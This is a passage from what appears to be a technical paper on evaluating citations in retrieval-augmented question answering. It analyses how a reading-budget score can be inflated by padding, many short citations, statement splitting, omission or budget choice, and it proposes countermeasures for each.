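| Strategy | Reading-budget score | Figure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the chosen passage first, then the other nine | 84% | Precision falls from 80% to 20% |
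| Cite the best sentence from each of the ten passages | 100% | Precision is 20% |
| Split each supported statement in two | 89% | The number of statements rises from 5 to 9 |
| Leave out the unsupported statement | 100% | The answer contains 4 of the 5 required facts |

**Good order with padding.** The chosen passage still supports four of the statements. The next passage in the list has a 2/9 chance of supporting the fifth, which raises the average score to 84%. The other eight passages neither raise nor lower the score. The padding also shows up in cited words per statement, which rises from 100 to 1,000.

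To make the score itself penalize over-citation, an evaluator can require all the text cited for a statement to fit within the budget. Citing everything then scores 0, but so does a statement with three good 100-word sources.

**Many short citations.** Ten 20-word sentences fit exactly within 200 words, so a system could score 100% by citing the best sentence in each passage, even if it can't tell which passages are relevant. Evidence density doesn't help, because at 40/200, or 20%, it is higher than the careful system's. The reader would have to open ten sources and make sense of ten sentences out of context. Besides reporting precision, the evaluator can count every citation as at least 100 words, which brings the score back to 38%.

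A system with four supported statements and one unsupported statement can raise its score by splitting the four into eight, so that 8 of 9 are supported instead of 4 of 5. Each new statement also gets its own budget. The evaluator can prevent most of this by dividing every answer into claims of similar size, regardless of sentence boundaries. A system could still add true, well-cited facts that nobody asked for. Counting the claims per answer would reveal the increase, but not whether the additions were useful.

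**Dropping hard statements.** Leaving out a statement is right if no source supports it. In the running example, though, two retrieved passages support the missing statement, so the reader loses a fact the system could have backed up. A correctness score detects the omission if the evaluator has a list of the facts a good answer should contain. The evaluator can also use that list as the denominator, which returns the score to 80%.

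Such a list is hard to write for open-ended questions. Gao and colleagues had a language model extract three claims from each ELI5 reference answer, and 112 of the 120 claims they inspected were relevant and accurate. Three claims cannot cover everything a good answer might contain, so a system could still drop difficult points that are not on the list.

A developer could pick the budget at which their own system looks best. The next table shows the score for citing everything in random order at five budgets. The careful system scores 80% at all five.

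| Budget in words | Two of ten passages support each statement | Six of ten support it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 60% |
| 200 | 38% | 87% |
| 300 | 53% | 97% |
| 500 | 78% | 100% |
| 600 | 87% | 100% |

When support is rare, the careful system stays ahead up to 500 words. When six passages in ten support each statement, it is ahead only at 100 words, so the proposed score fails the acceptance test at the suggested budget of 200 words. The careful system uses only half of that budget, while the padded list gives the reader two chances to find support. The score still reflects the reader's effort accurately, since two random passages would usually be enough, but it no longer shows that the system selected anything.

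The evaluator should therefore choose the budgets before seeing any results, and report at least one that covers a single passage. Rescaling the score against random citation also helps, just as F1 is rescaled against the cite-everything baseline. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) uses a similar rescaling for predictive models. At a budget of 200 words, the careful system's rescaled score is 68% when support is rare and −50% when it is common. The negative score indicates that the budget is too generous for those questions.

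No formula can determine how much a reader is willing to read. Cooper (1973) argues in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* that a measure is better the more plausible its simplifying assumptions are. Timing readers as they check citations would give a more plausible estimate of this than choosing a round number.

A claim that depends on three separate 100-word passages always fails at a 200-word limit, even with perfect citations, so the score would encourage systems to avoid such claims. The evaluator can instead allow 200 words for each passage in the smallest adequate set, or 600 words here. This does not make padding much easier, because if the three necessary passages are among ten in random order, the first six include all three only 17% of the time.

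The adjustment requires the evaluator to know the smallest adequate set, and some claims do not have a short one. "Most trials found no effect" depends on all the trials, and "no study has tested this" depends on a search that found nothing. Quoted passages may not be enough to verify either claim unless a review has already made the same point. An evaluator should count these claims separately and have people judge them, because a low score would be weak evidence that the system chose its citations badly.
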